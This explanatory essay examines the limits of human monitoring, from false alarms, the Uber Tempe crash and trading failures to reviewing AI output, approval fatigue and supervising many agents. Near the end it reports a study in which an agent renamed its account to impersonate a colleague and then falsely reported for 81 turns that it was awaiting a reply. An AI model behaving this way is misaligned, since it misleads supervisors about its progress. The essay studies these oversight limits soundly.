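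Many people stop checking alarms. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, calls the neglect of automation "disuse" and names false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the alarms were true, and most participants responded to roughly that proportion of them. If the pattern held when only 1 percent of alarms were true, and people chose which alarms to investigate at random, they would catch about 1 percent of the faults. The experiment didn't test true-alarm rates nearly that low, but it is worrying that people responded less often when fewer alarms were true.

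Whether it is reasonable to ignore such an alarm depends on how much a missed fault costs. At one minute each, checking the 10,098 alarms takes about 168 hours. If catching a faulty order saves $100, each minute of checking saves about $1 on average, and the trader's time is better spent elsewhere. If it saves $1 million, each minute saves nearly $10,000, and ignoring the alarm is a serious mistake even though the alarm is false 99 times in 100. Traders learn from experience how often the alarm is false much sooner than they learn what a missed fault costs.

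Someone also has to notice when the alarm itself breaks. An alarm may be silent because everything is fine or because it has failed, and Bainbridge doubts that operators will check one that has worked for a long time. Adding a second alarm to monitor the first leaves the same problem, since someone must then notice if the second one fails.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events almost to the hundredth of a second.

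The car had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking system could no longer respond within its limits. Uber had designed the system to leave such emergencies to the operator, and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

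The operator was looking down at a phone, which Fortune (2019) reported was playing a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She failed because she noticed too late, even though her response time of about a second was fast by the standards of the takeover experiments.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average in those experiments, and then braked hard on the dry road would have stopped within roughly 85 metres. This assumes a person could have seen Herzberg at night as soon as the sensors detected her, but even a later response would have reduced the impact speed. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

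The investigators ruled out fatigue and described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so her attention did not fade gradually as the car proved reliable. The 19 minutes are therefore not comparable to the 20 minutes after which Parasuraman and colleagues saw detection suffer. Because people also look at phones while driving ordinary cars, one crash cannot show how much of the distraction came from trusting the automation, though few people would watch a video for long while steering.

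The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's ineffective supervision of its operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed the pedestrian, or at least noticed that the first was looking at a phone. After the crash, Uber restored the Volvo's warning and emergency braking. It also told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to plan for inattentive operators before testing such cars.

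### Drivers who stayed attentive enough

Other people have supervised partly automated cars much more successfully. In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study of Tesla owners using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. Cameras and other equipment recorded their everyday driving. The owners used Autopilot for about a third of their miles and took back control in a tricky situation about once every nine miles. Fridman and colleagues concluded that the owners had stayed attentive enough to supervise the car.

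Frequent difficulties may have helped keep the owners alert. At 60 miles per hour, a difficulty every nine miles would remind them every nine minutes that Autopilot needed them. This fits the experiment in which people watched unsteady automation more carefully. But it doesn't explain the difference from Tempe well, because Uber's cars also needed frequent help. The New York Times reported shortly after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions.

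A better explanation seems to be that the owners could switch Autopilot off whenever a road looked difficult, whereas the Uber operator was at work, on her second lap of a set test route.

The two cases also differ in what counts as attentive. A driver who looks away for five seconds on an empty road was attentive enough in the sense that nothing went wrong. In 2021 another group at MIT, Morando and colleagues, found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on than just after taking back control. The owners may therefore have behaved a little like the Uber operator, but at safer moments. The 2019 study covered roughly 110,000 miles on Autopilot, so it would probably have missed a fatal lapse that happens once in a million miles.

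## How long people took to stop trading algorithms that went wrong

The operator in Tempe had less than six seconds to prevent the crash, but traders have sometimes had much longer. In three accidents between 2010 and 2022, an algorithm traded for 13 to 45 minutes before anything stopped it. A person can press a button in about a quarter of a second, so most of the delay must have come from noticing that something was wrong, diagnosing the cause, deciding what to do, or getting the stop to work.

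### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers, and in May 2010 each contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the market falls.

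On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company bought a lot of this insurance. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated what followed. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the main findings they released that September, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline at length.

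At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already nervous, the company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its target each minute was to sell 9 percent of the market's total volume from the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

A busier market therefore made the algorithm sell faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff found that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the average. At average volume, the algorithm would have sold about 260 contracts a minute and taken almost five hours to finish the order.

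Volume was also a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. Much of the trading came from intermediaries, who buy contracts and soon resell them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. Each resale added to the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster, without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

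At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. At its average pace, the algorithm alone would have filled them in about 24 seconds.

The pause exists because of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One sale can lower the price enough to set off the next stop order, and so on. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, or about half a percent, the exchange suspends trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopens the market with the same kind of auction it uses every morning, which sets a starting price from the accumulated orders.

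Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices stabilised, soon began to rise, and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting traders place the orders that led to the recovery. But CME Group was praising its own system, and the same statement urged regulators to require something similar in other markets. FIA also reported that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, though far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market. Prices had fallen so far by the time of the pause that buyers might have come in anyway. Still, the fall had lasted many minutes and ended within seconds of the pause, so the pause very likely played some part.

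The pause probably did not work by giving people time to think. Five seconds is longer than an average driver needs to take over an automated car, but too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing. Programs, and people who had already decided that prices were too low, did have time to send new orders. The auction probably mattered as much as the delay, because it matched these buyers with sellers all at once instead of one trade at a time.

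The pause applied only to the futures. Prices of many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of these shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash. The official account starts with the fund company's order, which arrived when buyers were already becoming scarce. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify every account in the E-mini market and found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. In slides of the same title, they concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

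But the same behaviour can do more harm in a thinner market. High-frequency traders tended to buy the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price rose. If they also sold to the last remaining buyers as the price fell, this would have little effect with 100,000 contracts on the buying side but a large one with 1,000. The official account drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent.

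The data company Nanex argued that the fund company never sent orders that would trade immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers instead of chasing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders were of this type. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Traders normally keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

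Whether a person could have stopped the crash depends partly on its cause, which is disputed. If the fund company's order was the main cause, someone there had 13 minutes to cancel it, which should have been plenty. But the algorithm was selling at the pace its instructions required, so the warning sign was the state of the market rather than a malfunction in the program. If the crash came from the way many traders' programs responded to each other, no single trader could have stopped it.

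### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes how the router came to trade without limit.

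The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that, if anything switched the function on, it would keep buying or selling even after the customer's order was complete.

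In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

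The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders reached the router and another of Knight's systems began to email a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read that kind of message.

The SEC concluded that the emails gave Knight a chance to fix the problem before the opening. There was enough time, because copying the missing code to one server would not have taken 89 minutes. But the message was not very helpful, because it named a function that Knight had not used for nine years, and the word "disabled" sounds reassuring. To spot the problem, a reader would have had to wonder why Power Peg appeared in the message at all.

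When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth began to trade without stopping. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. The trading moved prices sharply. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

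People noticed almost at once. Senior staff saw an unusual volume of shares building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of 9:30, according to The New York Times' *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*. If noticing took five minutes, it took about 40 more to stop the trading.

Staff spent much of that time working out what was wrong. The account collected shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares had come from. The monitoring screen showed how much Knight held but not how much it was allowed to hold, so people had to remember the limits. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures less accurate.

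The account had a $2 million limit. At the average pace of the accident, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second and would have passed the limit in less than one second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, they would have passed it in under a minute and a half. But the limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order, although Knight did automatically shut down some strategies of one trading group when their losses grew too large.

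While the router was still trading, the technology team tried to repair it, at one point by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. The fault was in the old code, which was still on all eight servers, so removing the new code allowed more customer orders to switch on Power Peg. The team's guess was sensible, because the new code was in use for the first time that morning and removing a recent change is a common way to fix a fault.

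The SEC's order does not say when this mistake happened. The New York Times analysed the exchange's trading volume that morning and found it 12 percent above the recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58 at six times the average, then fell sharply. The late peak would be consistent with a fault that spread from one server to eight, though it could have other causes.

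Knight could have stopped the faulty trading without knowing its cause by disconnecting the router from the market, but its technology staff had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The router carried at least 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, and disconnecting it would have failed many customers. Without a rule made in advance, an engineer would have had to weigh that certain harm against a problem of unknown size. Trying to fix the router first must have seemed less drastic.

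Knight put its loss at $461.1 million, according to Wagner. Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, that is about $170,000 a second. A quarter-second reaction time accounts for about $43,000, or 0.01 percent of the total, so staff who could react instantly would barely have reduced the loss. If Knight had disconnected the router after two minutes, it would have lost about $20 million at the same rate.

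The even rate is a simplification, but it gives a sense of the scale. Trading seems to have started slowly, so an early stop might have saved more than this rate suggests. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the settlement that the SEC (2013) announced, which is about what it lost in 70 seconds at the even rate.

Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

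### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London trading business, a person made the original mistake and approved it several times before a program acted on it. The timeline, in places exact to the second, is in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's order. One of the two tools the trader could usually choose from was unavailable. At 08:54, using the other, the trader entered 58 million in the quantity box instead of the value box. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth $7,684.40, and created orders to sell shares in 349 companies, worth $444 billion in total.

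The trader did check the total, in a box that normally shows the value of an order. The data feed behind that box had failed, so the system used a price of −1 instead of $7,684.40 and displayed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected, apart from the minus sign, which may not look odd on a sale. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through 40 screens. Some warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the orders. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. A soft block on the value of the whole basket might have revealed the mistake, but because the data feed was down, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".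 According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this warning.

A final window displayed a prompt to confirm a sale of about $196 billion, more than three thousand times the intended amount, and the trader clicked OK. The first orders reached the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader had spent no more than about 40 seconds on both windows. To read the warnings in that time, the trader would have had to read a full screen every second.

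A human was in the loop in the strict sense during this part of the accident, and no deadline forced the trader to hurry. The 711 warnings came from one mistake, and a single message showing $444 billion would have been far harder to miss. Citigroup's London desk lacked the New York desk's hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have cancelled the whole order.

The algorithm rejected another $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets, and began to sell the remaining $189 billion, but it was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. Other automatic checks soon suspended 242 of the 284 remaining orders, leaving $24.6 billion that could still trade. One of these checks stopped trading in a share if its price moved by 15 percent. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 percent during the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that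 a 5 percent threshold would have suspended more orders.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close.

The Citigroup team that monitored orders like these was on scheduled leave, and at 08:48 it had handed the job to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders. In the six seconds after 08:56:40, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The alerts showed that the orders came from a single trader, but the desk did not pass them on. Its staff saw the market falling, so they phoned other parts of the firm and searched the news to find out why. They did not realise that Citigroup was selling until after the trader had cancelled.

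A third team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its software filtered out most of the relevant alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by accident. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. Instead of the expected holding of about $1 billion, the system showed that the desk had sold $800 million of mostly European shares, and the figure was rising quickly. The trader returned to the order, saw the mistake, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the mistake cost it $48 million. The two regulators later fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

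The cancellation came 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the first sale. Noticing a problem took about 10 minutes and 20 seconds, or three-quarters of that time. Diagnosing the mistake, deciding to cancel and getting the cancellation to work took the other three and a half minutes. The notices don't break down those minutes further, but some of them were spent on repeated attempts to cancel.

If the trader had not opened the risk system, the next realistic chance to stop the selling would have been the email at 09:31, which nobody answered. At the same average pace, Citigroup would have sold about $3.5 billion by then.

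The covering desk had struggled before, in May 2018. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both as too large. The desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. Citigroup bought 2 million shares without the offsetting sale and lost $2.7 million. At the time, the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or link the two orders, so staff worked through the alerts one after another.

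### Fifty-eight blocks or sixty-five

The two British regulators describe the hard blocks differently. The FCA uses the term for two limits, one on orders worth more than $2 billion and the other on orders for more than 200 million shares, and found that they stopped 58 orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings.

Neither notice explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that one regulator counted orders and the other counted warnings. An order for 250 million shares at $10 each would break both limits, so it would produce two warnings but count as one order. If each limit produced at most one warning per order, seven of the 58 orders must have broken both.

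Adding the seven orders that the algorithm rejected for missing data and closed markets to the 58 would also give 65, but this is probably a coincidence. The algorithm rejected them after the trader had dealt with the 711 warnings, and the Prudential Regulation Authority counts its 65 hard blocks among those warnings.

### Where the minutes went

| | Flash Crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
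|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2:32 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. | 08:56:40 |
| Noticing | Not needed for the pause | At the opening or within minutes | 10 minutes 20 seconds |
| Diagnosing | Not needed for the pause | Much of the remaining time, with a wrong guess | Part of 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| Deciding | The exchange had set the rule in advance | No procedure for disconnecting the router | Part of the same 3 minutes 30 seconds |
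| Stopping | Automatic | One repair made the fault worse | Several attempts, within the same 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| Total | About 13 minutes 30 seconds | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| Position by then | $1.9 billion of futures sold | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | $1.4 billion of shares sold |
| Known loss to the firm | None published | Over $460 million | $48 million |

In all three cases, the position grew by an average of roughly $2 million a second, which is slow by the standards of high-frequency trading. A person could have prevented most of the trades in each case, though not the first few million dollars' worth.

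Better alerts would have done little for Knight after the opening, because its staff already knew something was wrong. They needed permission to disconnect the router without first understanding the fault. At Citigroup, the trader knew what to do within minutes of seeing the problem, so seeing it earlier would have helped most. If the trader had opened the risk system at 08:58 and then taken the same three and a half minutes, Citigroup would have sold about a third as much.

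Of the three cases, Citigroup's also comes closest to a success for human monitoring. The trader cancelled the order when less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had traded. But that was due in large part to the automatic suspensions and the algorithm's slow schedule, which gave the trader time to find the mistake by luck.

These cases probably make people look worse than they usually are. A trader who spots a bad order and cancels it within ten seconds causes no crash and no investigation, so nobody publishes a timeline. Regulators are also slow to publish their findings. The SEC issued its order on Knight more than 14 months after the accident, and the notices on Citigroup took two years. An equally detailed account of a fault in 2025 or 2026 may not appear until 2027 or later.

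## How much generative AI output a person can check

The Citigroup trader had no deadline for reading the 711 warnings, yet spent at most about 40 seconds on them. Generative AI puts many more people in this position, because it usually works slowly enough for a person to react but produces far more than a person can read, let alone check.

### How long a language model takes to decide

Language models are too slow for high-frequency trading. Even small ones take hundreds of milliseconds to respond, according to *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading systems. That is about as long as a person takes to press a button when a light flashes, and thousands of times as long as the 29 microseconds that London's fastest firms needed in 2015.

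A full trading decision takes much longer, because most systems consult the model several times. In TradingAgents, a popular free program, language-model agents act as analysts, researchers and risk managers and debate each trade. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed its fastest configuration at a median of more than 240 seconds per decision over five runs. The system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) buys shares only in a morning session, which takes a median of ten minutes. In *QuantHarness*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a language-model system for "high-frequency trading", but they tested it on prices summarised every one or four hours and acknowledge that it is not truly real-time.

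At these speeds a person can be in the loop in the strict sense. A trader who spent four minutes reading the agents' debate before approving a trade would only double the time that TradingAgents takes. But if the model writes or adjusts an ordinary trading program, that program runs at its usual speed, which is too fast for a person to approve each trade. Many slow agents acting on the same news can also jointly move prices, as Wang and Saxena found in a simulated market.

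Language models also take seconds or minutes to do other work. The two quickest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* average 0.6 and 1.1 minutes per benchmark task. That is plenty of time for a supervisor to stop a model, but may not be enough to work out whether to stop it.

### Fifteen hours of reading for every hour of writing

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a current Chinese model, produces 78.1 of them per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the model's speed is

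78.1 × 0.75 × 60 ≈ 3,500 words a minute

Adults typically read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so the model writes nearly 15 times as fast as a person reads. The model's longest possible answer, 384,000 tokens, would take 82 minutes to write and 20 hours to read.

In practice, the gap between how fast models write and how fast people read is often smaller. Models generate many tokens of intermediate reasoning that the user may never see, and agents pause while their tools run. If only one token in fifteen reached the user, a person could just about keep up with one agent, but not with the ten they could start just as easily.

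Checking a text takes longer than reading it, and the time depends more on what the text claims than on its length. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word company report containing 20 factual claims. At the speed above, the model writes it in 17 seconds. A person needs about four minutes to read it and, if each claim takes three minutes to look up, another hour to check it. The whole review takes more than 200 times as long as the writing. A reader who stops after four minutes can judge whether the report is clear and plausible, but those qualities are weak evidence that it is true, because language models are good at producing them.

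### When the code looks fine

Verification is easier to measure in programming than in most work, because researchers can establish whether code is correct. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less after a run of good results. One recalled thinking, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

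Some participants had deliberately saved effort on work that mattered little. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and the participant decided when it was ready. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

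Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful attempts and 5.8 minutes on failed ones. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so another five minutes might not have been enough to fix the defect in the failed attempts. At 10.8 minutes each, a person can check five or six short functions an hour, while an agent can write each of them in seconds.

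Participants checked the code beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 attempts, but often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise the evidence.

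Participants were also poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

The 39 percent depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Participants also had no stake in the code. One said the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem to deserve much effort, though people feel the same about plenty of real work.

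### Four hundred code reviewers

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which another person reviews before the changes take effect. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the website GitHub between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.8 percent in the last.

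The rise in approvals could reflect either the complacency that develops around reliable machines or better code. If 30 of every 100 pull requests deserved approval at first and 36 did later, a perfectly consistent reviewer would approve six more per 100.

Yu and colleagues could rule out that reviewers had become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code showed no clear trend over the same months. Approval of agent-written code rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date. This counts somewhat against the idea that the agents were improving, because a better model would help new and experienced reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would be a good reason for their approval rates to rise.

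The reviewers' comments give little sign of laxity. They did not become significantly shorter, less specific or less likely to ask for changes, and the reviewers withheld approval nearly two-thirds of the time. The study shows a real change in behaviour but not a decline in quality, because Yu and colleagues did not measure how many defects turned up in the code after approval.

They suggest that software could detect habituation from gradual changes in each reviewer's writing. Their best program classified batches of comments as coming from the first or second half of a reviewer's history. It scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for always guessing the second half. It also detected only a change in writing, which doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer had become less careful.

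### Thirty news items in a row

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, also found a decline when they asked 504 people to judge whether short news items were real or fake, and whether a person or a machine had written them. People's accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2 percent over their first ten items to 60.9 percent over items 21 to 30. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

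The 504 participants made 2,438 judgements, or fewer than five each on average, so few can have reached a twenty-first item. Those who did may have differed from the rest from the start. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory because they did not account for people dropping out. It fits the usual vigilance decrement, but it is too weak for an editor to use in deciding how many articles a fact-checker can handle.

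Accuracy at spotting machine-written text stayed at about 56 percent throughout. Loth and colleagues suggest that judging whether a text is true may be more tiring than judging who wrote it. A simpler explanation may be that people were already close to guessing about the author, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The texts came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so text from current models may be even harder to recognise.

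The median judgement took 34 seconds. Slower judgements about whether an item was true were correct 74.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for faster ones. Forcing everyone to slow down might not improve accuracy as much, because people who know a subject may choose to spend longer on it. At 34 seconds each, a reader could judge about 106 items an hour but would get roughly 30 of them wrong.

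### The 97 percent who click "approve"

A coding agent often stops to ask the user whether it may run a command. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of these requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People may approve almost every request and still be reading them. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans and form an opinion.

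Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

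This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but it has limits. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who click quickly, in which case some of the fall reflects their habits rather than fatigue. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automatic alternative. But even the early rate of 17 percent means about five in six testers approved the command before fatigue had much time to develop.

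Many users avoid permission requests, probably because reviewing them is tedious. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the agent's text-based version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

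Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a formula called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each visit from the supervisor takes. The largest number of robots that one person can keep busy is

number = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. While it works, the supervisor can spend two minutes on each of five other agents before returning to the first. The formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents.

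Six agents is the best case, because a supervisor who returns to an agent also has to remember what it was doing. If that takes one minute, each visit lasts three minutes and the number falls to 10/3 + 1, or four agents with a little time to spare.

The formula also assumes that agents finish one after another, but two will sometimes finish together, and one will have to wait. If the ten minutes and the two minutes are averages of exponentially distributed times, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 2.8 minutes per visit. The six agents then complete slightly less work than five would with no waiting. A seventh would add less than half an agent's worth of work, because it would spend so much time in the queue and lengthen the other agents' waits.

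| Situation | Works alone | Attention per visit | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 |
| One extra minute to remember the task | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Task and review both twice as long | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 |
| Slower model, ten-minute review | 75 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 |
| Faster model, ten-minute review | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 |
| Faster model, thorough review | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |

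The 75 and 40 minutes are the approximate times that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives for the company's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, respectively, to do a task on a computer in a simulation. The review times are invented. The newer model is faster and more successful, but a supervisor can keep fewer copies of it busy because each copy returns work for review sooner.

This loss is smaller than it seems, because a supervisor who spends ten minutes on each review checks six results an hour in both cases. Once there are enough agents to fill the supervisor's time, adding more or making them faster only lengthens the queue, and more work gets through only if each review takes less time.

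Agents can also take on much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks.

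Those hours are the time a skilled person would need, not neglect times. An agent may finish a day's human work in 40 minutes. Longer tasks generally let an agent run longer without help, which raises the numerator of the fraction, but they also leave more to review, which raises the denominator. The number of agents stays the same if both double, and falls if review time grows faster than running time. A 50 percent success rate also means that someone has to work out which half of the results are failures.

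Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests after it stopped at 5 a.m. Eight such agents could produce 24 pull requests a night, and at 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take one person an eight-hour working day.

### What happens while nobody is looking

An AI agent can go wrong while appearing busy, so its failures can be harder to notice than those of a robot that stops moving. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who glanced at the screen would have thought the agent was working normally.

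The same researchers analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically appeared 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was another 67 percent of the run. In a 40-minute task with evenly spaced steps, the error would occur after about 7 minutes and become visible about 27 minutes later. The team's true neglect time would be about 7 minutes, even though it ran for 40 without asking for input.

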